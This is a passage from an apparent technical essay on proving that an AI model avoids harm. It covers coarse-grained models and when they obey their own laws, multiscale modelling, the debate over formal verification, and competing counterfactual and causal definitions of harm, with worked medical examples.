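Papineau argues that selection often secures the meshing, because in everyday life and in many sciences a selection process defines the categories. A padlock and a combination lock work differently, but people keep the mechanisms that hold a door shut and throw away the rest, so the ones that remain all hold a door shut. Butterfield sketches the general process. In each round, the individuals in a favoured macro-state survive, and new ones in randomly chosen states replace the others. After enough rounds, almost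 the whole population is in the favoured macro-state, whatever states its members started in. Feedback control has a similar effect. If a controller brings every micro-state into one target group, T sends all the groups into the target, so meshing follows.

This answer is convincing where some process selects or corrects outcomes. It partly supports a level that describes health, since bodies repair themselves and doctors treat the sick. It gives less support to a level that describes harm in general. A broken leg, a lost pension and a false belief about a medicine are all harms, but they develop in different ways, and no single process steers them towards a common outcome. Selecting for one outcome also doesn't guarantee another. If developers train an assistant on users' ratings, they select for conversations that users rate highly, and some of those may still harm users.

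Butterfield contrasts two properties that take many physical forms, fitness and being locked. What makes a cockroach fit is very different from what makes a daffodil fit. Biology still has general truths about fitness, but there is little general theory of locked things. Whether harm is more like fitness or more like being locked is an empirical question. People can usually recognise harm, but that does not settle the question, because they can usually recognise a locked door too.

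## What to do when a level fails the test

If a level has no laws of its own, a developer can still repair it by redrawing the groups, keeping a record of past macro-states, using the level only under certain conditions, replacing exact laws with bounds, or joining the level to models at other scales. Each repair has a drawback that determines which safety properties the repaired level can support.

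### Redrawing the groups

Butterfield examines two general recipes for redrawing the groups of a deterministic system. One is to merge the different groups that members of a single group move to. The merged groups may overlap, because members of two groups can move to the same group, so we keep merging until none do. The result meshes by construction, but its groups are liable to be so large that they carry little information.

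The twelve-hour clock is an extreme case. When it moves one minute at a time, most minutes in hour 3 lead to another minute in hour 3, but the last leads to hour 4, so we merge hours 3 and 4. For the same reason we merge hours 4 and 5, and so on until all twelve hours form one group. The same happens if we group users as unharmed or harmed. Some unharmed users become harmed while others do not, so the recipe merges the two groups, and we can no longer state the safety property.

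The other recipe splits each group according to where its members go. Hour 3 splits into 3:00–3:58, which stays in the hour, and 3:59, which leaves it. But 3:58 now moves to the new group while 3:57 does not, so the larger piece fails the test. Butterfield notes that, in general, splitting once need not restore meshing. In a finite system repeated splitting must eventually stop, but it may stop only at the micro-states. Here each round splits one more minute off each hour, and after 59 rounds only the 720 individual times remain.

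The unharmed/harmed grouping needs only one split, into informed and misinformed, because the example was built that way. Real users might also need to be split by age, other medicines they take, or whom else they ask for advice, and someone has to measure each added variable. Butterfield remarks that scientists seldom rely on such general recipes and usually redraw groups using specific knowledge of the system, such as which quantities it conserves.

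He also suggests starting from the dynamics instead of a given grouping. A state and all the states that can eventually follow from it form a set that the system cannot leave. If this set contains no harmed state, a system that starts in it never causes harm. Showing this would be a complete safety proof, with no need to predict anything else about the system. The five-state example has no such set, because every unharmed state has some chance of leading to harm.

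### Keeping a memory

Past macro-states can supply information that the present one omits, as two successive positions of a ball reveal its speed. In principle, this always works for a simulated environment. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models in which developers could test an AI agent before releasing it, and proves that the complete history of the agent's actions and their outcomes can always serve as the state of such a model.

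The drawback of tracking histories is their number. Three macro-states over ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. One can merge histories that give the same predictions, as an ε-machine does, or summarise the history as a belief about whatever the level leaves out.

Suppose that we record only whether the user is harmed, and we know that she started out informed. Let b be the probability that she is now misinformed, given that she is still unharmed. After another step without harm, Bayes's rule gives

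b′ = [0.09(1 − b) + 0.70b] / [0.99(1 − b) + 0.80b].

Her chance of harm at the next step is 0.01 + 0.19b. As b rises from 0 to 0.09 to 0.15, the risk rises from 1.0 to 2.7 to 3.8 per cent, which matches the full table. The pair "unharmed, with belief b" therefore has its own law, although "unharmed" alone does not. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove the general result that such beliefs reproduce the original model's statistics if the starting belief is correct.

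That condition matters because a developer may not know how many users were misinformed at the start. Moreover, b is the same for everyone with the same record. An informed user and a misinformed user who have both been unharmed for three steps therefore have the same b, although their actual risks are 1 and 20 per cent. Memory can recover a missing variable only if that variable leaves traces in the record. A ball's speed can be calculated from its successive positions, but a false belief may leave no trace in a record of steps without harm. Recording the user's messages would probably help, since a misinformed user may ask different questions.

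### Restricting the conditions

Physicists routinely use laws that hold only within a certain range. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, treat a fluid as continuous and leave out the tiny fluctuations that molecules produce at small enough scales. "It's not an exact equation," the physicist Michael Landry told Quanta Magazine (2026), but an engineer designing a water pipe can ignore the difference.

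We can restrict the unharmed/harmed level in a similar way. Suppose a pharmacist phones the user after every message and corrects any false belief before the next one. Each step then starts with an informed user, so the risk per step is always 1 per cent. The risk over two steps is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent, within the regulator's limit of 5 per cent. The risk stays within the limit for up to five steps (4.9 per cent) but exceeds it at six (5.9 per cent).

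The two-group description now has a law, but the law depends on the pharmacist checking the variable that the description omits. The restriction therefore simplifies the proof but not the monitoring. If the pharmacist misses one misinformed user in ten, at random, the two-step risk rises only to about 2.2 per cent. But the misses may not be random. An attacker could target users who never answer the phone, and a low average miss rate would then give no protection.

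### Replacing laws with bounds

A safety proof requires only an upper limit on what can happen, not a prediction of what will happen. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that includes verification, rely heavily on this difference. An *over-approximation* is a coarse model that allows everything the detailed system can do and possibly more. If the coarse model can never reach a bad state, neither can the system.

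The usual way to establish this is to find a *simulation relation*, which has nothing to do with running a computer simulation. It is a relation R that pairs detailed states with coarse ones and meets three conditions:

1. R pairs every detailed starting state with some coarse starting state.
2. Whenever R pairs s with a, and s can move to s′, then a can move to some a′ that R pairs with s′.
3. R pairs bad detailed states only with bad coarse states.

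Given a run of the detailed system, we can build a matching run of the coarse model by applying the second condition at each step. If the detailed run reaches a bad state, the coarse run does too. The converse may fail, because the coarse model may contain runs that match no run of the detailed system.

Every grouping has an over-approximation, provided that no group mixes bad states with good ones. We allow a move from group A to group B whenever at least one member of A can move to a member of B. For the clock, hour 3 may be followed by hour 3 or hour 4. We can then prove that hour 5 never comes directly after hour 3, but not that hour 4 ever comes, because the coarse model also allows a run that stays at hour 3 forever. Over-approximation therefore works well for safety properties in the narrow technical sense but poorly for liveness, and it can also fail for hyperproperties such as secrecy.

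When chance is involved, we replace each unknown probability with a range. An unharmed user's chance of harm per step lies between 0.01 and 0.20, whatever she believes. Her risk over n steps therefore lies between 1 − 0.99ⁿ and 1 − 0.80ⁿ. The three-group level gives the exact risk.

| Steps | Lower bound | Exact risk if informed at the start | Exact risk if misinformed at the start | Upper bound |
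|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37.7% | 72.9% | 89.3% |

The bounds are correct in every row, but they do not settle whether the assistant meets a limit of 5 per cent over two steps, because that limit lies between the lower bound of 2 per cent and the upper bound of 36 per cent. To prove compliance from the two-group level alone, the chance of harm in the worst unharmed state would have to be at most about 2.5 per cent per step, or about 0.5 per cent per step if the same limit applied over ten steps.

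When a bound is inconclusive, a common response is to find the states that make it loose and split only those. Here that means separating informed from misinformed users. Using bounds also means less splitting, because we can stop once the bound is tight enough instead of continuing until the totals agree exactly.

The three-group level fails the exact test if an informed user's chance of harm is 0.0100 after a short message and 0.0101 after a long one. If her chance of staying informed is 0.0001 lower after the long message, her two-step risk still lies between 3.70 and 3.72 per cent. More generally, if shifting a total probability of at most δ would make the rows in each group agree, the predicted risk over n steps is wrong by at most nδ. With δ = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.02 percentage points after two steps, but it could reach ten percentage points after a thousand. An approximately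 lawful level can therefore support a proof about a short conversation but be of little help in a proof about years of use.

This repair is the most widely applicable, but someone has to find the worst case. In the example, we can read it from a table as 0.20. Among real users, the worst case may be someone with a severe allergy who follows a recipe exactly, and her risk may be close to 1. A bound that covers every user, including her, would be true but nearly useless.

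### Joining models at several scales

Some systems have no single scale at which everything relevant is visible. Batterman (2011), in *The Tyranny of Scales*, asks how to model a material whose dominant behaviour changes with the length scale. There are good models of the atoms and of the whole object, but it is often hard to connect them.

In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green use the steel in a railway track as an example. At the scale of the track, steel looks uniform, and under small loads it deforms in proportion to the force on it, by an amount that depends on its stiffness (Young's modulus). At the atomic scale, it is a lattice of iron and carbon. Between these scales, it has cracks, boundaries between crystal grains, and regions with different crystal structures. These structures largely determine the stiffness, but the equations for the whole track leave them out, and so does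 a model of a small, perfect piece of lattice.

*Homogenisation* is a mathematical method for getting from the irregular material to the smooth equations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a *representative volume element*, a sample large enough to contain a typical mixture of structures but small enough to count as a point in the track.
2. Describe the arrangement of structures in the sample statistically.
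3. Find an imaginary uniform material that would respond to forces in the same way.
4. Use the stiffness of that material in the equations for the track.

Averaging the ingredients fails because their arrangement also matters. For example, a block could be made of alternating layers, half heat conductor and half perfect insulator by volume. It would conduct heat half as well as a solid conductor along the layers, but not at all across them. The proportions are the same in both directions, so they cannot explain the difference. Batterman and Green therefore also describe the sample with correlation functions, such as the probability that two points a given distance apart lie in the same material.

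Homogenisation works only when the irregularities are much smaller than the object. This condition fails near some transitions, such as the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, because fluctuations occur at every size and no small sample is typical. Physicists then use *renormalisation*, which coarse-grains the system a little at a time and tracks how its description changes.

The simplest example is a long row of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Let t be how closely neighbours agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If we ignore every second magnet, the rest form a row of the same kind, with t² in place of t. Repeating this takes a row that starts at 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. A row that starts at 0.5 approaches zero sooner. The two rows differ in detail, but at a large scale both behave like collections of independent magnets. In two or three dimensions,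 strong enough agreement grows with each round, which is why permanent magnets are possible.

Homogenisation supplies the constants for a large-scale law that someone has already written down. Renormalisation also shows which details stop mattering at larger scales, and so why materials made of different atoms can obey the same law.

### What the reductionist can still explain

Batterman takes the success of multiscale methods as evidence against reductionism. In *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, Franklin (2021) agrees that modelling from the bottom up is not always the best method, but argues that small-scale facts can still explain why larger-scale variables work.

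His test case is the toughness of steel. A model that assumes a perfect lattice predicts that steel should be far more brittle than it is. Real steel contains *dislocations*, places where the regular pattern of atoms is out of line. When something strikes the steel, the dislocations move and absorb energy that would otherwise break bonds between atoms. But steel can be brittle where a hard compound called cementite blocks their movement.

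Nobody would have found this by scaling up a perfect lattice. But once researchers knew about dislocations, they could explain their behaviour from below. In the Peierls–Nabarro model, a dislocation's width is a balance between the energy cost of misplaced atoms, which tends to narrow it, and the elastic energy of the surrounding lattice, which tends to widen it. A version of the model also gives the stress needed to move a dislocation:

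σ = [2μ / (1 − ν)] exp[−2πd / (b(1 − ν))].

Here μ and ν are elastic constants, d is the distance between the atomic planes that slide past each other, and b is the size of the displacement in the lattice. If ν is 0.3, raising the ratio d/b from 0.7 to 1 reduces the exponential factor about fifteenfold. The ratio is high in metals, so their dislocations move easily, and low in ceramics, which crack instead. Most other facts about the individual atoms make little difference, which is why "dislocation" is a useful variable.

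The explanation also shows where the variable stops being useful. If the lattice becomes too disordered, for instance near the melting point, nobody can distinguish a dislocation from the general movement of atoms. A safety case needs this kind of information because a regularity that developers have only observed in tests may fail without warning in new conditions. A lower-level explanation gives some idea of which conditions would break it. Franklin concedes that the model may take some of its constants from experiments or from models at other scales, so it explains why the variable works but does not derive the behavior of steel from atomic physics alone.

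In the five-state example, "misinformed" plays a role like that of dislocations, because averaging over unharmed users hides it. Finding such variables for real users requires empirical work.

People may also be more like bone than steel. Bone repairs and remodels itself, so its structure changes with use. Batterman and Green report that much of the increase in fracture risk with age is independent of bone density. Two bones of equal density can differ in strength because the internal struts of one form a more open network. Users similarly adapt to an assistant by learning to trust it, ignore it or work around it, so a relation between messages and beliefs measured last year may no longer hold.

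### Choosing a multiscale method

In *Beyond Reduction and Emergence*, Rice (2024) argues that modellers should choose a method based on how independent the scales are, which large-scale quantities can be measured, whether small-scale changes affect large-scale ones through intermediate structures, and how varied those structures are.

If the scales are fairly independent and the system is fairly uniform, separate models may be enough. Rice cites a study of how plants respond to extra carbon dioxide. In the short term their leaves lose less water, but over decades plant cover can increase, and the additional plants use more water. The researchers ran one set of simulations with the slow variables fixed and another with them free to change. The two sets gave different results for drainage, water use and several other measures. The method worked because the processes ran at different enough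 speeds and because averages described the vegetation reasonably well.

Spider silk needs a different method because its strength depends on small protein crystals, and simulating every atom takes too much computation. The modellers built a representative volume containing a protein crystal, repeated it along the thread and simulated stretching the result. They could then compare the calculated stiffness with laboratory measurements.

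An assistant and its users are a hard case by Rice's criteria. Messages take seconds, beliefs may last for months, and some injuries develop over years, which suggests a separate model for each scale. But the scales are not very independent, because a user's fear changes what she types next. Researchers can measure hospital admissions but mostly not false beliefs. Users also vary so much that a "representative user" would hide those most at risk. A method that combines scales would probably have to model vulnerable groups separately instead of averaging over them.

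### One language for many models

David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a formal language that could hold many scientific models, each with its own domain of validity. The domains would overlap, and no single model would have to cover everything from molecules to societies.

For the medical assistant, one model might describe how messages change a user's beliefs, another how her beliefs affect the doses she takes, and a third how a dose affects her body. A proof about her health would have to use all three. For each pair of connected models, someone would have to show that the two agree within a stated error wherever both apply. The third model might be valid only for adults with healthy livers. If the second allows a user outside that group, the proof has a gap. A checker could report the gap, but closing it would require scientific evidence that a formal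 language can't supply.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the science is good enough. In his example, engineers verified properties of the Perseverance Mars rover's software, but not its physical landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He argues that proofs about harm would require models of human bodies and minds far beyond what we can build now. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about its starting conditions. Better automated theorem proving would not meet these objections, because they concern the premises of a proof, not the deductions from them.

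One reply under the post argued that Dickson had attacked an unnecessarily ambitious version of the proposal. Proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a body. A proof about the future does not always require a simulation either. For example, a frictionless weight on a spring with stiffness k has constant total energy E, so its distance from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). Proving this does not require calculating where the weight will be at any future time.

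Participants also debated whether physics reduces in a general way to the models that engineers use. Defenders of formal verification held that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary life. They said scientists understand how those laws lead to chemistry, fluid dynamics and solid mechanics, and can usually say what each approximation leaves out. Critics replied that each approximation works only for particular problems. Engineers simplify differently for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they often build in large safety margins to suppress effects that no model captures. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not in practice predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under pressure.

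The defenders' strongest evidence comes from simulations that start from basic physics and have no adjustable parameters. For decades, a standard method of this kind underestimated the band gap, an important property of semiconductors. Researchers knew about the error and did not tune the method to hide it, which suggests that its successes elsewhere did not come from tuning either.

Fluids are also evidence for the defenders' view. Delacrétaz (2026) states in *Boulder Lectures on Thermal dynamics and Hydrodynamic EFTs* that fluctuating hydrodynamics, a theory of flow that includes random fluctuations, emerges in essentially any system of many locally interacting parts above absolute zero. Energy can leave one place only by moving to another, so it spreads out slowly, while most other details quickly become random. The slow quantities are therefore enough to state a large-scale law.

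Franklin's distinction resolves much of the disagreement. The defenders are probably right that physics determines the engineers' models and can in principle explain them, but the critics are right that engineers usually cannot derive those models without first observing the large-scale behaviour. One defender said he probably agreed with the critics about formal verification and was arguing only the narrower point about physics.

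A proof can use an approximation that holds only locally, as long as someone can state its range and its error. Engineers have learned these limits for bridges through long experience, and a computer could check that a new design follows their rules. Theories of belief and persuasion have no comparable record. They also lack the conservation laws that make hydrodynamics so general, since a single sentence can create or remove a false belief.

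### Smaller world models and what they lose

A detailed world model may take too much compute to run often enough for thorough testing. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri ask how far a developer can shrink one without the agent being able to tell. They compare the many world models that share an *interface*, which is the statistical relation between an agent's actions and the outcomes it receives.

One way to shrink a model is *bisimulation*, which merges two states if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of each outcome and of moving to each merged group. This is lumpability with actions and outcomes added. Each state in the smaller model is a group of original states, so people can usually interpret it. But the result may not be the smallest possible model, because bisimulation merges only states that behave identically.

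Further savings are possible if one state's behaviour is a combination of the others'. Suppose that for every sequence of actions and outcomes, the probabilities starting from four states satisfy

w₄ = w₁ + w₂ − w₃.

We can then delete state 4 and represent it by weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the other three states. The weights add up to 1, and the model still gives the correct probability for every outcome. But a "probability" of −1 of being in state 3 has no ordinary meaning, and nobody can run the model by choosing its states at random. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri show that a developer can always remove this kind of redundancy by allowing such weights. Some interfaces have no model that small if the weights must be ordinary probabilities.

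No single world model is best for every purpose. A developer who wants to know what an agent could learn needs the *ε-transducer*, which extends the ε-machine to systems that receive actions. Each of its states groups histories that give the same predictions for every possible future sequence of actions. It is the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past, but a model that also uses hidden facts about the world may be smaller. Tracing a bad outcome back to its causes requires a model that can run backwards, and only some models can do so while keeping the same interface.

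Losing interpretability can make a safety property impossible to check on the reduced model. If the property mentions misinformed users, a verifier has to know which states of the model represent them, and after a reduction with negative weights there may be no such states. The smaller model may take less compute to run and be correct about every message, yet no longer contain the level of description at which the property was stated.

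Even a reduction without negative weights can merge states in which a user was harmed with states in which she wasn't, because the interface includes only outcomes that reach the agent. Suppose one user stops writing because the assistant's advice put her in hospital, and another stops because her question has been answered. If neither writes again, the agent receives nothing more from either, and bisimulation merges the two cases. To prevent this, a developer has to add harm to the outcomes that the model must preserve, which requires a definition of harm precise enough to apply to every state of the simulation.

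## How to state harm, and what goes wrong

A computer needs four things to apply a definition of harm to every state of a world model. It needs an outcome variable that records what happened to the person, a *utility* (a number for how well off each outcome leaves her), a default to compare with what happened, and a causal model to work out what would have happened otherwise. For the medical assistant, the outcome might be the user's health a month after the conversation, the utility a score for that health, and the default a conversation in which the assistant gave no advice.

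### The counterfactual comparative account

The definition with the most support among philosophers is the *counterfactual comparative account*. An action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Suppose the agent took action a and outcome y followed. Let ā be the default action and y* an outcome that might have followed it. If utility depends only on the outcome, the harm is

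h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)), summed over every y*.

The probability is conditional on a and y because how someone responded to the actual action is evidence about how she would have responded to the default. The "max" leaves out cases where the default would have been worse for her. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, and averaging the harm over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm before anyone acts.

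Their main example is a choice between two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 80 per cent survive. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer the gentle treatment because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

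The causal model gives each patient three independent hidden traits. Half the patients are robust, 40 per cent are resistant to the gentle treatment and 20 per cent are allergic to the risky one. Without treatment, only robust patients survive. The gentle treatment also saves those who are not resistant to it, and the risky treatment saves everyone who is not allergic to it. Survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. Anyone who dies after the gentle treatment is not robust and would have died anyway, so the gentle treatment's harm is 0. The risky treatment harms patients who are both robust and allergic, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

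| Treatment | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Risky | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last column equals the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

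The difference in harm between the two treatments comes entirely from the causal model. For either treatment, a randomised trial would show that half of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive. These figures are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, because nobody can observe whether the one treated patient in five who dies would have lived without treatment. Even the figure of 0.1 for the risky treatment depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. It would be 0.2 if every allergic patient were robust and 0 if none were.

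### Weighing harm against benefit

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from its utility:

V = U − λh.

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. With λ = 1, the gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for a user, Alice, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An agent that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however strong the penalty. It rescales or cancels the investment, because variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause. A harm penalty separates the assistant's effects from the market's, so a harm-averse agent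 makes the trade if its penalty λ is above about 12. If the developer sets λ lower than that, the agent is still reckless and multiplies Alice's investment by 20.

They also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The outcome was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, accepting a 2 per cent smaller average effect reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent. These results were calculated from the model, without giving any patient the lower dose. The calculation also assumes that a patient who responds better than average to one dose would respond correspondingly better to any other. Trials cannot check this because they don't observe the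 same patient under two doses at once.

Richens and colleagues prove that penalising bad outcomes more heavily is not always an adequate substitute for counterfactual reasoning. For any objective that scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome, they show that, under mild conditions, some change in how outcomes arise will lead an agent with that objective to choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely. It also presupposes the counterfactual definition of harm, so it gives someone who doubts that definition no reason to adopt it.

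### When the injury would have happened anyway

The counterfactual account has trouble with *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him.

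Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this by using Halpern's definition of actual causation, which allows us to hold other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. They also replace the default action with a default utility d. An event X = x harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is less than d.
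2. There is an alternative x′ such that x rather than x′ caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, simply switching to x′ with nothing held fixed would not have led to a worse outcome.

For Batman, let H be the heart attack, C the flight of the cannonball, S death from the heart attack, K death from the cannonball, and D death from either. The equations are S = H, K = C and not S, and D = S or K. In fact H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If we change H to 0 and let the equations determine the rest, K becomes 1 and Batman still dies, but if we also hold K at its actual value of 0, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default utility is that of being alive.

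Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a second version of their formula, which counts only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that nothing determines which paths to count, so a modeller can choose whichever paths give the desired result.

Richens and colleagues reply that no single formula could be right, and they give two stories to show it. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander shoots Bob dead to spare him from an enemy about to torture him to death. Many people would say the thief harmed Bob and the bystander did not. Yet the equations and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both stories, so a formula that uses only these must treat them alike.

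They also give a counterexample to the causal definition. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer attempted the rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the rescue succeeds. Under the causal definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

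The objections on both sides are sound, and they suggest that the definitions suit different tasks. An inquiry into an accident should be able to blame an assistant for bad advice even if the user would have found the same advice elsewhere, which favours the causal definition. An agent choosing among many possible doses needs a definition it can compute quickly, but the causal definition requires a search over alternatives and over sets of variables to hold fixed. That search is intractable in large models, although Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed in practice to be small.

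### Who sets the default

The default also has to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Either definition gives this intuitive answer if the default is that Robin gets no clubs. If Batman has bought Robin clubs every season for years, Beckers and colleagues think the default should change, and then Batman does harm him. Similarly, they would call not tipping a waiter harm in the United States but not in much of Europe, even though the physical events and the preferences can be identical in both places.

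They also criticise the use of a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action matches it, so the definition gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison, so we can compare the drug with no treatment instead. On this view, a claim that an assistant harmed someone is incomplete until it specifies the baseline. A company could therefore prove that its assistant causes no harm compared with a careless human adviser, when the regulator wanted a comparison with a careful one.

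### Three treatments in a circle

Comparing treatments in pairs raises a further problem. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) measures harm as the probability that a patient does worse on a new treatment than on the existing one. In its invented example, doctors choose among three ways of handling tuberculosis. The outcomes, from worst to best, are (1) death within a year, (2) tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, (3) tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, (4) latent tuberculosis, (5) a cure with side effects and (6) a cure without them.

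| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients get outcome 1, and 5/6 get outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get outcome 2, and 1/2 get outcome 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get outcome 3, and 1/6 get outcome 6 |

Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients who develop resistant tuberculosis but would otherwise have had latent tuberculosis. Let p be the share of patients who would die without treatment but develop resistant tuberculosis on strong antibiotics. The probability of harm is then 1/2 − p. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1/6, strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and benefit the rest. By the same calculation, weak antibiotics benefit between a half and two thirds of patients compared with strong ones. But going without treatment is better than taking weak antibiotics for between two thirds and five sixths of patients.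 A doctor who switches whenever a change benefits at least as many patients as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

The circle arises because this measure counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The formula from Richens and colleagues weighs gains and losses and does not produce such a circle. If a doctor switches only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, each switch raises expected utility, so no series of switches can return to its start. But the formula has a different weakness when the utilities are the ranks 1 to 6 and all three treatments therefore average 3.5. Any positive λ then favours whichever treatment is already the default, because harm is measured against the default and only the default has none.

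Sawant and Stensrud instead prefer *interventionist harm*, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing treatment. Each treatment has a single expected utility, so the ranking cannot be circular. A well-run trial is enough to estimate these utilities, because nobody has to know how the same patient would have fared under both treatments.

Their alternative does not make the distinction that motivated the counterfactual formula. The gentle and risky treatments both have an expected utility of 0.8, so they count as equally harmful, although the risky one kills people who would have lived. The ranking of treatments also depends heavily on the utilities. If the six outcomes score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with 6.0, followed by weak ones with 5.0 and no treatment with 4.2. With scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order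 is reversed. Both sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud state that suitable scores can produce any order of the three treatments.

Choosing between the two measures therefore means deciding whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A regulator who thinks it is will need counterfactuals, which trials alone cannot supply.

### Harm as a penalty in training

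In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) build the counterfactual measure into reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good outcomes. In their opening example, four patients each get either surgery or medication at two points in time. Operating both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient does worse than they would have on medication. Operating only the first time gives a total of 29 and reduces the harm rate to a quarter.

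Their method replaces the usual reward Y with

R = Y − β × HR,

where HR is the probability that the chosen action leaves someone in this state worse off than a reference action would, and β sets the size of the penalty. A standard learning algorithm then maximises the new reward. In simulations, this reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high, and Li and colleagues also applied it to data on HIV treatment.

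Since no data set shows both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, the method has to assume how they are correlated. If the outcomes follow bell curves with means r and r′ and standard deviations s and s′ for the chosen and reference actions, then

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. It then harms 36 per cent of people if ρ = 0 and 13 per cent if ρ = 0.9. The observed data fit both values equally well. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of values, but a proof that the harm rate stays below 20 per cent would hold for some of those values and fail for others.

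### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a user asks the medical assistant whether she can safely double her dose. The assistant wrongly answers yes, and she doubles it and falls ill. If the assistant had not answered, she would have found the same bad advice on a forum. A minimal model has two variables: A, which is 1 if the assistant gives the wrong answer and 0 if it gives none, and D, which is 1 if she falls ill. In this model D = 1 whatever A is, so the assistant did not harm her under either definition.

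We now add a variable R for following the forum's advice, with R = 1 − A and D = max(A, R). In fact A = 1, R = 0 and D = 1. If we hold R at 0 and change A to 0, she stays well. So the assistant's answer caused her illness, and it harmed her under the causal definition. We can also let A take a third value for a correct answer, after which she neither doubles the dose nor reads the forum.

| Model | Default action | Default utility | Counterfactual formula | Causal definition |
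|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D only | No answer | Good health | No harm | No harm |
| R added | No answer | Good health | No harm | Harm |
| R added | No answer | Illness | No harm | No harm |
| R and a correct answer added | Correct answer | Good health | Harm | Harm |

The events are the same in every row. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its passenger, Bob. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, the harm was not strict, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict.

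Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that new variables affect a causal verdict only if they change the shape of the model, for example by adding a path from cause to effect. R adds such a path, from the assistant's silence to the illness by way of the forum. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that the answer to "Did this cause that?" can alternate between yes and no without end as variables are added, even if each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones.

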